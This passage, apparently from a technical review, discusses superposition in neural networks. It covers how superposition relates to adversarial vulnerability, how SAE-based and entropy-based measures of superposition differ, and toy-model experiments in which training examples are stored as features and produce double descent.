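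Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised a similar possibility without mentioning superposition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition of "useful but non-robust", even though its fragile part carries no information about the class. This resembles interference from an unrelated feature. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment with fixed targets rules this out as the full explanation, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

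So attacks on image classifiers work partly by changing fragile patterns that do predict the target class, as well as by activating unrelated features. Superposition can still complete this account by explaining how a network stores so many weak patterns and why changing some disturbs others. Stevinson and colleagues likewise present interference as a complement to explanations based on the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers another possible connection, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

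Superposition might also explain attacks that non-robust features cannot. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with fixed targets, a network trained on PGD examples reached 23.7 percent on ordinary images, but one trained on the new perturbations reached 2.5 percent. These attacks seem to exploit peculiarities of one network, which could include overlaps that other networks don't share. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and say they never attributed all adversarial examples to non-robust features.

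Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds are. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, they checked how much the same perturbation changed the average prediction of four separately trained copies. About 40 percent of successful attacks had little effect on the copies when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2 percent did at 8/255. Large attacks therefore rely mostly on patterns that different networks share, while many small ones are specific to one network. Adversarial training protected against both kinds, so it is a poor way to isolate one cause.

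Changing the data instead of the training method does not isolate superposition either. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produces some robustness. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy under attacks of 3/255 was 42.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent after training on the original images. Under attacks of 8/255, it was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues would expect a gain because the data contain fewer fragile features. A defender of superposition could explain the same gain by arguing that a network with fewer useful features to represent needs less overlap.

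### Do robust models drop the non-robust features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two theories in the toy model. Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes the model abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. Elimadi accepts that superposition causes adversarial examples, but if this explanation is correct, it weakens the evidence for that claim, because lower superposition is then a by-product of becoming robust and need not be what makes the model robust.

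The first experiment used the same dimensions as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features of equal size. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. This is evidence that adversarial training does more than shrink the weights. But Elimadi chose that range because the effect appeared consistently there, so it may not occur at other levels.

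To build data with known robust and non-robust features, Elimadi then generated the values as before, multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 (the robust features), and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 (the non-robust features). At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinary model dropped none.

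The match is perfect, but the amplitudes nearly guarantee that the 70 features cannot survive an attack. The attack's length is a tenth of the average input length, almost all of which comes from the 30 large features. The numbers below follow from Elimadi's published data code, in which an active feature takes a value between S and 1 before scaling.

| | Sparsity 0.78 | Sparsity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
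| Average input length | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Attack length | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Largest possible value of a weak feature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Typical combined length of all active weak features | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Smallest value of an active strong feature | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The attack is five to seven times as large as the largest value a weak feature can have. On a typical input, the attacker could erase every active weak feature and still have much of the attack's allowed length left, but could not erase even one strong feature. No arrangement of directions can protect the weak features, because the attacker can remove them from the input before the model stores anything. In the first experiment, by contrast, the attack at a sparsity of 0.90 had a length of about 0.3, which was too short to erase an active feature, since those had values between 0.9 and 1.

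Dropping the weak features also hardly raises the reconstruction error, because at a sparsity of 0.90 all 70 together contribute about a quarter of one percent of the input's squared length. The experiment thus shows that adversarial training removes features that are tiny compared with the attack. It is much weaker evidence about the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, because those features help to predict a label and the toy model has no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the construction is only an approximation.

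Geometry may still influence what the model drops. The 30 strong features already have to share 20 dimensions, so any weak feature the model keeps must overlap with some of them. Elimadi reports that dropped features had more harmful overlaps than retained ones, but this is weak evidence because the calculation first rescales all directions to the same length, which magnifies directions that the model has shrunk almost to zero. A better test would repeat the experiment with 100 hidden dimensions, enough to store every feature without overlap. If adversarial training still removed the same 70 features, their removal would not depend on superposition.

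## A second measure of superposition that gives the opposite result

Gorton and Lewis inferred the amount of superposition in ResNet18 from how well SAEs reconstructed its activations. Bereska and colleagues also use an SAE, but to count features. In many of their experiments, adversarial training raised the count. They conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, but whether it does depends on what they counted.

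### From activations to effective features

The calculation applies to one layer with N neurons. The researchers train an SAE on the layer's activations. Each of its D coefficients, called latents, stands for a candidate feature. They run many inputs through the network, add up each latent's activation over all of them, and divide by the total for all latents:

p_i = Σ_s |z_{i,s}| / Σ_j Σ_s |z_{j,s}|

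Here z_{i,s} is the activation of latent i on input s. The Shannon entropy H of these shares is larger when activation spreads more evenly over the latents, and its exponential is the number of effective features F:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i,  F = e^H

F ranges from 1, when a single latent has all the activation, to D, when all latents have equal shares. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in an ecosystem. Rare species add little to this count. Dividing F by N gives ψ, the number of effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1.

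Take an SAE with four latents, trained on a layer with two neurons:

| Total activation of each latent | Shares | H | F | ψ = F/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

In the second row ψ is below 1, although the layer still uses four features and has room for only two perpendicular directions. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's theorem on compressing messages. The example shows that this is not literally true, because a rare symbol adds little to the average length of a message, while a rare feature still needs a whole direction to itself to avoid interference. They do advise using the measure to compare networks, not as a literal count of features.

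The paper's figures for the small language model Pythia-70M support that advice. In one 512-dimensional layer, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but the text gives only 5,600 effective features, or about 11 per dimension. Elsewhere, the paper gives 10,000 effective features for the same layer, or about 20 per dimension.

### Validation and dependence on the dictionary

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 ReLU output models, each of which compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity varying from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated a reference value for each model directly from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on the model's activations and calculated F from those latents. The correlation between F and the reference values was 0.94. When they applied the norm-based measure from the original toy experiments to the SAEs' weights, it gave values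 of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

This shows that the SAE step roughly preserves the ranking of models that differ greatly in sparsity. It does not show that the measure can detect the effect of adversarial training, because none of the 100 models was adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis's robust toy models would be a good test because their features are known.

F also depends on the SAE's settings. On a task with a limited number of meaningful features, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising because the SAE split single features into smaller and smaller pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether.

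Splitting can happen even when the data have very few features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data with only two underlying features, in which an SAE with 1,000 latents achieved a better combination of reconstruction and sparsity than the best SAE with two. If an SAE spread its activation over all 1,000 latents, F could be in the hundreds.

The penalty also causes a problem when comparing networks whose activations differ in size. Doubling all activations multiplies the SAE's squared error by four but its penalty only by two, which has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient. An SAE with a fixed coefficient may therefore find more features in a network just because its activations are larger. Bereska and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 throughout and, unlike Gorton and Lewis, do not list standardized activations among their SAE settings. Adversarial training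 could change the size of the activations, which may account for part of the change in F.

### The adversarial training experiments

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained networks against PGD attacks with limits ε of 0 (ordinary training), 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

They varied the complexity of the task by changing the number of classes (2, 3, 5 or 10) and the dataset, since Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) is harder than MNIST. To vary capacity, they changed the width of the networks. Fully connected networks (MLPs) with one hidden layer had 8 to 512 hidden units, and convolutional networks (CNNs) with one hidden layer had 8 to 64 filters. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter of the standard to twice the standard.

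They trained a separate SAE for each layer, with four times as many latents as neurons. They calculated F on ordinary and attacked images and divided it by its value for the ordinarily trained network. The table shows how F changed.

| Networks and data | Condition | Change in effective features |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs and CNNs, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 2 classes | Rose to as much as twice the baseline |
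| | 3 classes | Rose at ε = 0.1, then fell below the baseline at ε = 0.3 |
| | 10 classes | Fell by up to 60 percent, most of all in early layers |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 8 units or 8 filters | Fell for every number of classes |
| | 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Early layers | Fell by up to 50 percent |
| | Last two stages | Rose to as much as four times the baseline |
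| | Quarter width | The late rise vanished and the early fall was smaller |

To combine the results, they fitted a straight line to F against ε and divided its slope by the baseline, so a slope of 1 means that F is 30 percent above the baseline at ε = 0.3. They ranked the four class counts from 1 to 4. Each step up in rank lowered the slope by about 0.75, which reduces F at ε = 0.3 by about 22 percent of the baseline. Slopes were on average 1.47 lower for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

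In ResNet-18 the slope rose steeply with width and approached 80 in the widest network. This does not fit the stated attack sizes, because at ε = 0.3 a slope of 80 would put F at 25 times the baseline, far more than the fourfold rise reported for the last stages. The attacks on CIFAR-10 probably had a much smaller limit. At 8/255 (about 0.03), a common limit for this dataset, the same slope would put F at about 3.5 times the baseline. The PGD step size of 2/255 also suits a limit of that size.

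The average for ResNet-18 also hides the fall in its early layers, because Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters. Each stage has roughly four times as many parameters as the one before, so the last stage gets about three quarters of the weight.

### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues propose that the direction depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In what they call the abundance regime, the task is simple or the network large, so the network has room to add features that help it resist attacks. Only the scarcity regime, in which the task is complex or the network small, matches the original prediction. There, the network becomes robust by keeping fewer features, which may overlap less.

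The width experiments are the best evidence for this explanation, because counts fell in small networks and rose in large ones on the same ten-class task. But the researchers did not calculate the ratio, so the theory does not predict where the switch should occur for a new network. Some results also contradict the theory. MLPs trained on two classes sometimes had lower counts than those trained on three, although two classes should leave more spare capacity. The researchers cannot explain why the largest falls occurred in the first layer of MLPs but the second layer of CNNs.

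The abundance results may not involve superposition. Bereska and colleagues report them relative to a baseline, so we can't tell whether ψ was above 1. Suppose a hidden layer of 512 units has 60 effective features after ordinary training and 120 after adversarial training. ψ has risen only from 0.12 to 0.23, and by their definition neither network is in superposition. Bereska and colleagues found the increases in wide networks trained on simple tasks, where such low values are most likely. An increase would contradict the superposition hypothesis only if features already outnumbered neurons or came to outnumber them.

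Even then, the result would contradict only the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. A network could become more robust in another way, such as by learning features that small perturbations cannot change, and still be vulnerable to the remaining interference.

### What the three measures count

Researchers have now used three measures to study the effect of adversarial training on superposition.

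| Measure | Calculated from | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension (norm-based) | Weights of a toy model | More feature directions, or longer ones | Angles between directions, and how often features are active |
| SAE reconstruction error | Activations, with a fixed number of latents per input | More features active on each input, or activations that are hard to fit for other reasons | How many different features the network uses across the dataset |
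| Effective features per neuron (entropy-based) | SAE latents, summed over the dataset | Activation spread more evenly over more latents | Angles between directions, and which features are active together |

Reconstruction error and the entropy measure can move in opposite directions. Suppose one network activates the same 40 features equally on every image, while another activates 8 features per image from a pool of 1,000. An SAE limited to 8 latents per image must omit 32 features in the first network, but it could reconstruct the second perfectly. The second network therefore has lower reconstruction error, even though its F is about 1,000 and the first network's is only 40. If adversarial training made features more specialized in this way, Gorton and Lewis would find less superposition and Bereska and colleagues would find more, in the same network.

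The two groups also studied different tasks. The ResNet18 networks distinguished 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas Bereska and colleagues used at most ten classes. According to their theory, ImageNet could put a network the size of ResNet18 in the scarcity regime, where both measures should show a fall. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the tasks.

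Even when the norm-based and entropy measures both rise or both fall, they can change by very different amounts. Elimadi's toy model, for example, dropped 70 weak features and kept 30 strong ones. If the stored directions have length one, the norm-based measure falls by 70 percent, from 5 to 1.5 features per dimension. But F falls by only 27 percent, from about 41 to 30, because the weak features have a thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude and together make up only 7 percent of the total activation. A real SAE might miss the weak features from the start, and then F would hardly change.

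A measure closer to the definition of superposition would count only features that can be read back. Shi and colleagues propose such a measure, called the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a given type of decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. It distinguishes recoverable features from ones that merely overlap, but calculating it requires knowing what the features are.

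### More features can mean less interference

Adding features to a crowded layer raises the smallest total overlap they can have, but a network need not be anywhere near that minimum.

Two hypothetical layers have two dimensions each, and each layer uses all its features equally. The first stores four features as two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. The second stores three features in directions at 0, 10 and 20 degrees.

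| | Four features, spread out | Three features, crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Effective features per neuron | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum of squared overlaps (each pair counted in both orders) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Largest shift in one readout | 1.41ε | 1.71ε |

The layer with fewer effective features has more interference, and an attacker can shift its readouts further. The ReLU widens the gap because, when one feature is active, it removes the negative overlaps of the antipodal pairs but not the positive overlaps of the crowded directions. A change in F therefore does not show whether interference has increased or decreased.

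Attacks also depend on which features the attacker can activate together. Gorton and Lewis found more active latents on attacked images, but Bereska and colleagues found that the difference in F between ordinary and attacked images varied unpredictably and was sometimes negligible. Both findings could be true, because F describes the whole dataset and could stay the same while the number of active latents per image rose.

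### An experiment that could settle the question

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues consider both sets of SAE results. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether this mechanism is necessary or how common it is in deep networks generally.

The missing experiment is the reverse of what both groups did. It would change superposition directly in a trained network, hold the task fixed, and measure robustness. Stevinson and colleagues came closest when they kept one class direction perpendicular to the others, but only in a toy classifier. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), an earlier study of image classifiers, reports that classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels did better when they relied on neurons that respond to a single kind of input. It analysed robustness to label noise, not to attacks, and such neurons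 do not guarantee that a layer's features are perpendicular.

Bereska and colleagues suggest limiting superposition through the architecture, for example by using softmax linear units as the activation function. One could also add a term to the training loss that penalizes overlap between feature directions in the intermediate layers. Either way, the experimenter would compare networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy on ordinary images, and would not use adversarial training. If interference causes much of the vulnerability, the networks with less overlap should withstand larger perturbations.

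It is hard to change the overlap without also changing the features. A network trained to reduce overlap may drop its fragile features, which could make it more robust whether or not interference matters. The experimenter would therefore need to check that the network still represented the same properties, and include a control that removed features without rearranging the rest. It would also help to run the reverse experiment, moving the features' directions closer together and testing whether the network becomes easier to attack.

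Experimenters could also use such networks to test the measures, since they would know which network had more overlap and could check whether reconstruction error and F ranked them correctly. This is currently possible only in toy models, because penalizing overlap in a real network requires reliable estimates of its feature directions, and those estimates come from the same SAEs whose reliability is in doubt.

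## A toy model that stores training examples as features

Henighan and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on limited datasets to find out whether networks store training examples the way they store features. Earlier toy models had nothing to memorize because they learned from an unlimited supply of new inputs. If networks do store examples this way, memorization may be easier to study than superposition in general. Researchers have to estimate a real network's features, but if they have its training set, they know exactly which examples it could have memorized.

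### Why memorization suits superposition

Superposition causes little interference when features are rare and seldom occur together. A feature that represents a single training example is active on only one of the T examples in the training set, so its density is 1/T, the lowest possible for a feature that occurs in the set at all. Two such features never occur together, because each input is only one example.

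In the feature pentagon, two active features could cancel or reinforce each other, and no choice of bias could fix this. When each training example has its own feature, the only possible error is a false signal for an example that is not present, which a negative bias can remove. In an online discussion of the work by Henighan and colleagues, a co-author therefore called memorization the ideal case for something like superposition.

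### The experiment

Each input had 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999, so a typical input had about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues scaled every input to length one and treated all features as equally important. They gave the model two hidden dimensions so they could plot the results.

Each dataset size T had its own model, trained for 50,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer, using the whole training set at every step. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then fell gradually to zero. Weight decay was 0.01. Training in two dimensions often got stuck, so some experiments used several random seeds, and only the model with the lowest training loss was kept.

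In each model, the columns of W are the feature directions, and the hidden vector of training example X_i is h_i = WX_i. With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered without order, but the hidden vectors lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. These models arranged their training examples the way earlier toy models arranged features.

With about 5,000 examples or more, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Most examples contain at most one of those five features, so the hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, with a few outliers for examples that contain more than one. Between these two regimes, neither the features nor the hidden vectors showed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rose.

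A rough calculation shows why the size of the dataset affects whether the model stores examples or features. Each input has length one, so a model that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1 on each example. Storing one example perfectly removes 1 from the total error over the T training examples. Storing one feature perfectly removes T/10,000, because 10,000 equally common features share the squared length of the T examples. Storing an example therefore reduces the error 100 times as much as storing a feature when there are 100 examples, but only a tenth as much when there are 100,000.

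When the model generalizes, it represents five features, which make up on average 0.05 percent of the squared length of a new input. Nearly all of the error therefore remains, even if the features form a perfect pentagon.

### The dimensionality of an example

To follow the change from one regime to the other, Henighan and colleagues extended feature dimensionality to training examples by replacing the feature directions with hidden vectors:

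D_{X_i} = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length one. In a regular polygon every hidden vector has the same length r, so the numerator is r². Each term in the denominator is r² cos²θ, where θ is the angle between examples i and j. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, and the cosines of the doubled angles add up to zero around a polygon with three or more corners, the denominator is r²T/2. Therefore

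D_{X_i} = 2/T

The length r cancels, and the T examples together use exactly the two dimensions available. The examples in the small datasets followed this formula. In the large datasets, five features had high dimensionality, but clearly below the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute the difference to the other 9,995 features, whose small contributions add up in the denominator.

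A model can give its examples a dimensionality of 2/T without being able to tell them apart. If four examples lie at two points in perpendicular directions, two at each point, each has a dimensionality of 1/2, the same as if the four formed a square. The evidence for memorization therefore comes from the plots and the measure together.

The measure also seems to work poorly outside this model. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Göring, London and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network on artificial functions, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, but the dimensionality of the examples did not distinguish the two cases. Göring and colleagues add that there is no standard way to extend the measure beyond autoencoders.

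### How a polygon can store any number of examples

Henighan and colleagues state that, given unlimited numerical precision, the model can use two dimensions to memorize any number of orthogonal examples of length one, and they give an explicit construction.

The inputs contain no negative numbers, so two examples can be orthogonal only if they have no active feature in common. Place the hidden vectors h_1, ..., h_T at the corners of a regular polygon with radius r, and set

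W = Σ_i h_i X_iᵀ

Because the examples are orthogonal and have length one, WX_i = h_i, as intended. The column of W for a feature that occurs in example i is h_i multiplied by the feature's value in that example. The features of one example therefore point in the same direction but have different lengths, so a plot of the features looks scattered even though the examples form a regular polygon.

Now give the model example j. On the features that belong to example i, the readout before the bias is X_i multiplied by h_i · h_j, which is r² cos θ_ij. Set the bias on those features to (1 − r²)X_i. The sum is

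X_i [ 1 − r²(1 − cos θ_ij) ]

For the example that is present, θ = 0 and the bracket equals 1, so the model returns the example exactly. For every other example the bracket has to be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes it. The nearest neighbours, at an angle of 2π/T, are the hardest to remove. Recall is exact for all T examples if

r² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

For five examples this gives r² = 1.45 and a bias factor of −0.45, the same values as in the lengthened feature pentagon. The bias distorted weak signals there, but it causes no distortion here because a memorized example always has the same strength.

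This difference also helps explain why the model can place many examples in a polygon but only five features. With r² = 45.8, the value required for a 30-sided polygon, the model would output zero for any feature value below 0.98. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the same model with one active feature at a time and values between 0 and 1. They proved that regular polygons with five to eight corners are points where training can stop. They conjecture that, with more than eight features, a regular polygon containing all of them is such a point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

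### What limits the polygon

The required radius grows quickly. The table lists the norm of W, which is r√T, and the norm of the bias, which is (r² − 1)√T, at the smallest radius r that allows exact recall.

| Examples (T) | Dimensionality of each | r² | Norm of W | Norm of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5.24 | 7.2 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 45.8 | 37 | 245 |
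| 100 | 0.02 | 507 | 225 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 50,700 | 7,100 | 1,600,000 |

The radius grows with T because neighbouring corners of the polygon must stay at least √2 apart, the distance between two orthogonal examples of length one in the original 10,000 dimensions. For large T, the smallest sufficient radius r is about T/4.4.

The trained models followed this pattern only at first. The hidden vectors and feature directions grew longer until T was about 30, then shortened rapidly in the middle range. Under the construction, the norm of the bias should overtake the norm of W at seven examples. An outside replication found that the bias norm starts out smaller and then overtakes the weight norm.

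The length of training may have set the limit near 30. An AdamW step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, and the learning rates in this schedule add up to 25, so a parameter can move by only about 25 over the whole run. A typical feature needs a bias of about −14 with 30 examples and about −25 with 40, so the model probably could not have learned to recall many more examples exactly. Weight decay also works against large weights, but at this strength it would, on its own, shrink a parameter by only about a fifth over the run.

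If the polygon stops growing, the model recalls neighbouring examples along with the correct one. Suppose it stores 100 examples but keeps the radius and bias factor that suit 30. It returns the correct example at full strength, its two nearest neighbours at 91 percent, the next two at 64 percent and the two after those at 19 percent.

The correct example still has the largest output, so this result would pass a test that checks only which output is largest. *More findings on memorization and double descent* (Hobbhahn, 2023) used such a test on inputs with a single active feature of value 1, and found that the network could store a practically unbounded number of them. Hobbhahn thinks weight decay and other training settings explain the remaining failures.

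Numerical precision also limits how many examples the model can handle. The model computes the strength of the correct example as r² + (1 − r²), a small difference between two large numbers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors would overwhelm the result somewhere above 10,000 examples.

Shi and colleagues give a more general bound. If each of m hidden coordinates lies between −R and R, and values must be at least δ apart to be distinguishable, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable hidden vectors. A model with this readout cannot use most of them for exact recall, because each output is positive only on one side of a line in the hidden plane. Every example therefore needs a line that separates it from all the others, and an example in the middle of the polygon has none. Henighan and colleagues occasionally saw training fail for a related reason.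 The examples settled on two circles of different sizes, with wide gaps where the circles met, because otherwise no line could have separated each example on the smaller circle from the rest.

A model that stores many examples as the corners of a polygon should also be easy to attack. With 30 examples, W can stretch a change in the input by a factor of 26. If inputs may be slightly negative, a perturbation of length 0.054 is therefore enough to move the hidden vector from one corner to the next, and the model would then return the neighbouring example in full. Henighan and colleagues did not report any attacks on their models, so this prediction comes only from the construction.

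### Data-point features as a theory of overfitting

These results are the basis for the theory that a network overfits when it stores data-point features in superposition and generalizes when it stores generalizing features instead. Henighan and colleagues call the theory naive and expect it to be "overly simplistic", but think it may point towards something useful.

A network can store individual examples without superposition, so the two halves of the theory are separable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied a two-layer ReLU network that removes noise from images. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, the loss has a local minimum in which each example occupies its own hidden unit. When they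 trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the photographs appeared in its weights. When they trained it on 10,000, the weights captured general statistics of the images instead. Superposition becomes necessary for storing examples only when there are more examples than dimensions.

*Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) reports a similar switch in a very different model, the Hopfield network. Hopfield networks model associative memory by recovering stored patterns from corrupted versions. In this case the patterns are built from shared features, and when this makes them correlated enough, the network switches from storing the patterns to storing the features. This makes it less likely that the two regimes are peculiar to the ReLU output model.

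The fall in the length of the weights is weaker evidence for a switch. *How does memorization affect l2?* describes a small network trained on random inputs with random labels, so it had nothing general to learn. The length of its weights also rose and then fell as the dataset grew.

In the online discussion, a reader questioned whether the polygon of examples is the less general solution. The reader argued that if there are fewer examples than features, T data-point features explain the training set as well as 10,000 features would, with fewer parts, and that nobody can tell from the training data alone which description produced them. One author replied that the original features do give a lower error on new inputs in this experiment, but agreed that the relevance to real data depends on what those data are like. The author suspected that language contains an enormous number of very rare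 features, such as particular restaurants or street intersections. What counts as memorization therefore depends on how new inputs will be generated, which the experimenters decide in a toy model but nobody knows exactly for real text.

The same group later found cases that fit neither category. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary results, reports that the disorder in the middle range was partly a failure of training. By trying many learning rates, the researchers found that memorizing solutions have the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, far beyond the 5,000 at which the original models had begun to generalize. From about 1,000 examples, however, these solutions store clusters of examples that share features. A direction for such a cluster represents more than one example but is not one of the features that generated the data.

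Clusters may also explain why the rough count predicts a switch near 10,000 examples rather than 500,000. The count is based on a model storing one example at a time, but a cluster reduces the error on several.

### What the setup was chosen to favour

Henighan and colleagues say they chose the task to produce the most extreme version of the effect, and that they had to tune carefully to elicit it. Four choices matter most.

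The examples are nearly orthogonal. Two random inputs share 0.01 active features on average, and about 99 percent of pairs share none. Exact memorization still becomes difficult as the dataset grows, because each example overlaps with more of the others. Among 30 examples, about four of the 435 pairs share a feature, while with 1,000 examples, each one overlaps with about ten others. Photographs of cats or sentences in English have far more in common than these examples do.

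All examples have the same length, which is convenient but not necessary. The construction also works for unequal lengths if we divide each example's contribution to W by its squared length and adjust the bias to match. Shorter examples then need larger weights, which makes the solution harder to reach.

The features are extremely sparse, which makes the examples nearly orthogonal. There are also so many features that most examples contain more than one. Less extreme values can also work, as Hobbhahn obtained similar polygons with 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99.

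Finally, the toy model only has to reproduce its input. The general rule is to copy every feature, which the model can't do with only two dimensions. The alternative is to copy a few examples very well. A classifier or language model has to produce something other than its input, and a simple rule may fit most of its training data. It could learn that rule and store only the exceptions, so data-point features and generalizing features might coexist instead of one kind replacing the other as the dataset grows.

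## The double descent curve in the toy model and its replications

Some random training sets are easier to memorize than others, so Henighan and colleagues trained four models at each dataset size, each on a different training set, and averaged their errors on new inputs. As the dataset grew, the average test error rose and then fell again, with a clear peak between the sizes at which the models stored examples and the sizes at which they stored features.

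### How large the bump is

At the peak, the trained models had a test error of about 1.01, slightly worse than the error of 1 they would get by outputting only zeros.

After the bump, the error cannot fall far below 1. Storing five features perfectly lowers it by 0.0005, and a small constant output for each feature the model ignores could lower it by roughly another 0.0007. The bump is therefore several times as high as the total drop in error from generalizing. Still, as Henighan and colleagues point out, only the models that store features do better than chance on new inputs.

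With two hidden dimensions, then, the curve has the shape of double descent, but it does not end with a model that performs well.

### Why the peak needs no label noise

Many demonstrations of double descent add random errors to the training labels, which a model can fit only by memorizing them. The toy model's training data has no such errors, because the correct output is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to compression. Two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features without some error, and this error takes the place of the random label errors.

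Suppose features A and B occur together in one training example. A model that stores the whole example can use A as evidence for B, which is correct for that example. In new inputs A and B are independent, so the same inference leads the model to predict B when only A is present.

The polygon construction gives an idea of when this starts to matter. A new input shares an active feature with about one in 100 stored examples and activates each of those at about a tenth of its full strength. These partial activations point in different directions and largely cancel. With T stored examples, the squared length of the new input's hidden vector is on average T/10,000 of a stored example's. The vector is therefore a tenth as long as a stored one when there are 100 stored examples, about a third as long when there are 1,000, and equally long when there are 10,000.

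Short hidden vectors are harmless, because in a polygon of 30 examples the negative bias suppresses anything below 98 percent of full strength. Above that cutoff the output grows very fast, and an example activated at 110 percent is reconstructed at 5.6 times its true size. A model that stores few examples therefore mostly suppresses new inputs, but one trained to store thousands may produce large, wrong outputs for them. Trained models stop forming an exact polygon well before 10,000 examples, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how large these errors could be.

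### Width, weight decay and training length

A bump in a model with two hidden dimensions could be specific to that width, or could occur because it is hard to train a model in so small a space. Henighan and colleagues therefore varied both the number of hidden dimensions and the dataset size, again averaging four models for each combination. Test error rose in some regions as data was added, and in some regions as the model was widened. Training gave much more consistent results with more than three dimensions, so poor optimization is unlikely to be the whole cause.

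They used models with four dimensions to study the training settings. Reducing the weight decay or training for more steps made the bump higher, and raising the weight decay from the usual 0.01 to 1.0 removed it. Earlier studies of double descent in ordinary networks had found the same effects.

Both settings limit how large the weights can become, which may be why they matter. Weight decay shrinks a parameter in proportion to its size, so it cancels even the largest AdamW steps once the parameter reaches 1 divided by the decay coefficient. At a weight decay of 1.0, no parameter can stay much above 1. In two dimensions, biases of that size allow exact recall of only eight or nine examples. At 0.01 the balance point is 100, which the parameters of these models never approach, so the length of training limits their size instead. Four dimensions offer more room, so the exact numbers would differ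 in the models that Henighan and colleagues tested.

### Jermyn's replication

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with two hidden dimensions after seeing preliminary results. Jermyn found the same sequence of stored examples, a disordered middle range and stored features, with high test error in the middle. The numbers differed considerably:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
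|---|---|---|
| Start of the middle range | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Start of generalization | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test error | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Repeated runs gave the same differences. Neither side could explain them, although Jermyn had followed the published description as closely as possible. Henighan and colleagues suspect that some training setting differed, and say they care more that the transition exists than exactly where it occurs.

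A test error of 5,000 means the outputs were typically about 70 times as long as the inputs. The polygon construction can produce outputs of that size, because a few hundred stored examples returned at several times their true size would be enough. Jermyn's models had peak biases about three times as large as those in the original models, and larger biases go with a steeper response above the cutoff. But tripling the bias would by itself multiply the squared outputs by only about nine. The rest of the gap could arise if new inputs often crossed the cutoff in Jermyn's models but rarely in the original ones, though nobody has checked this.

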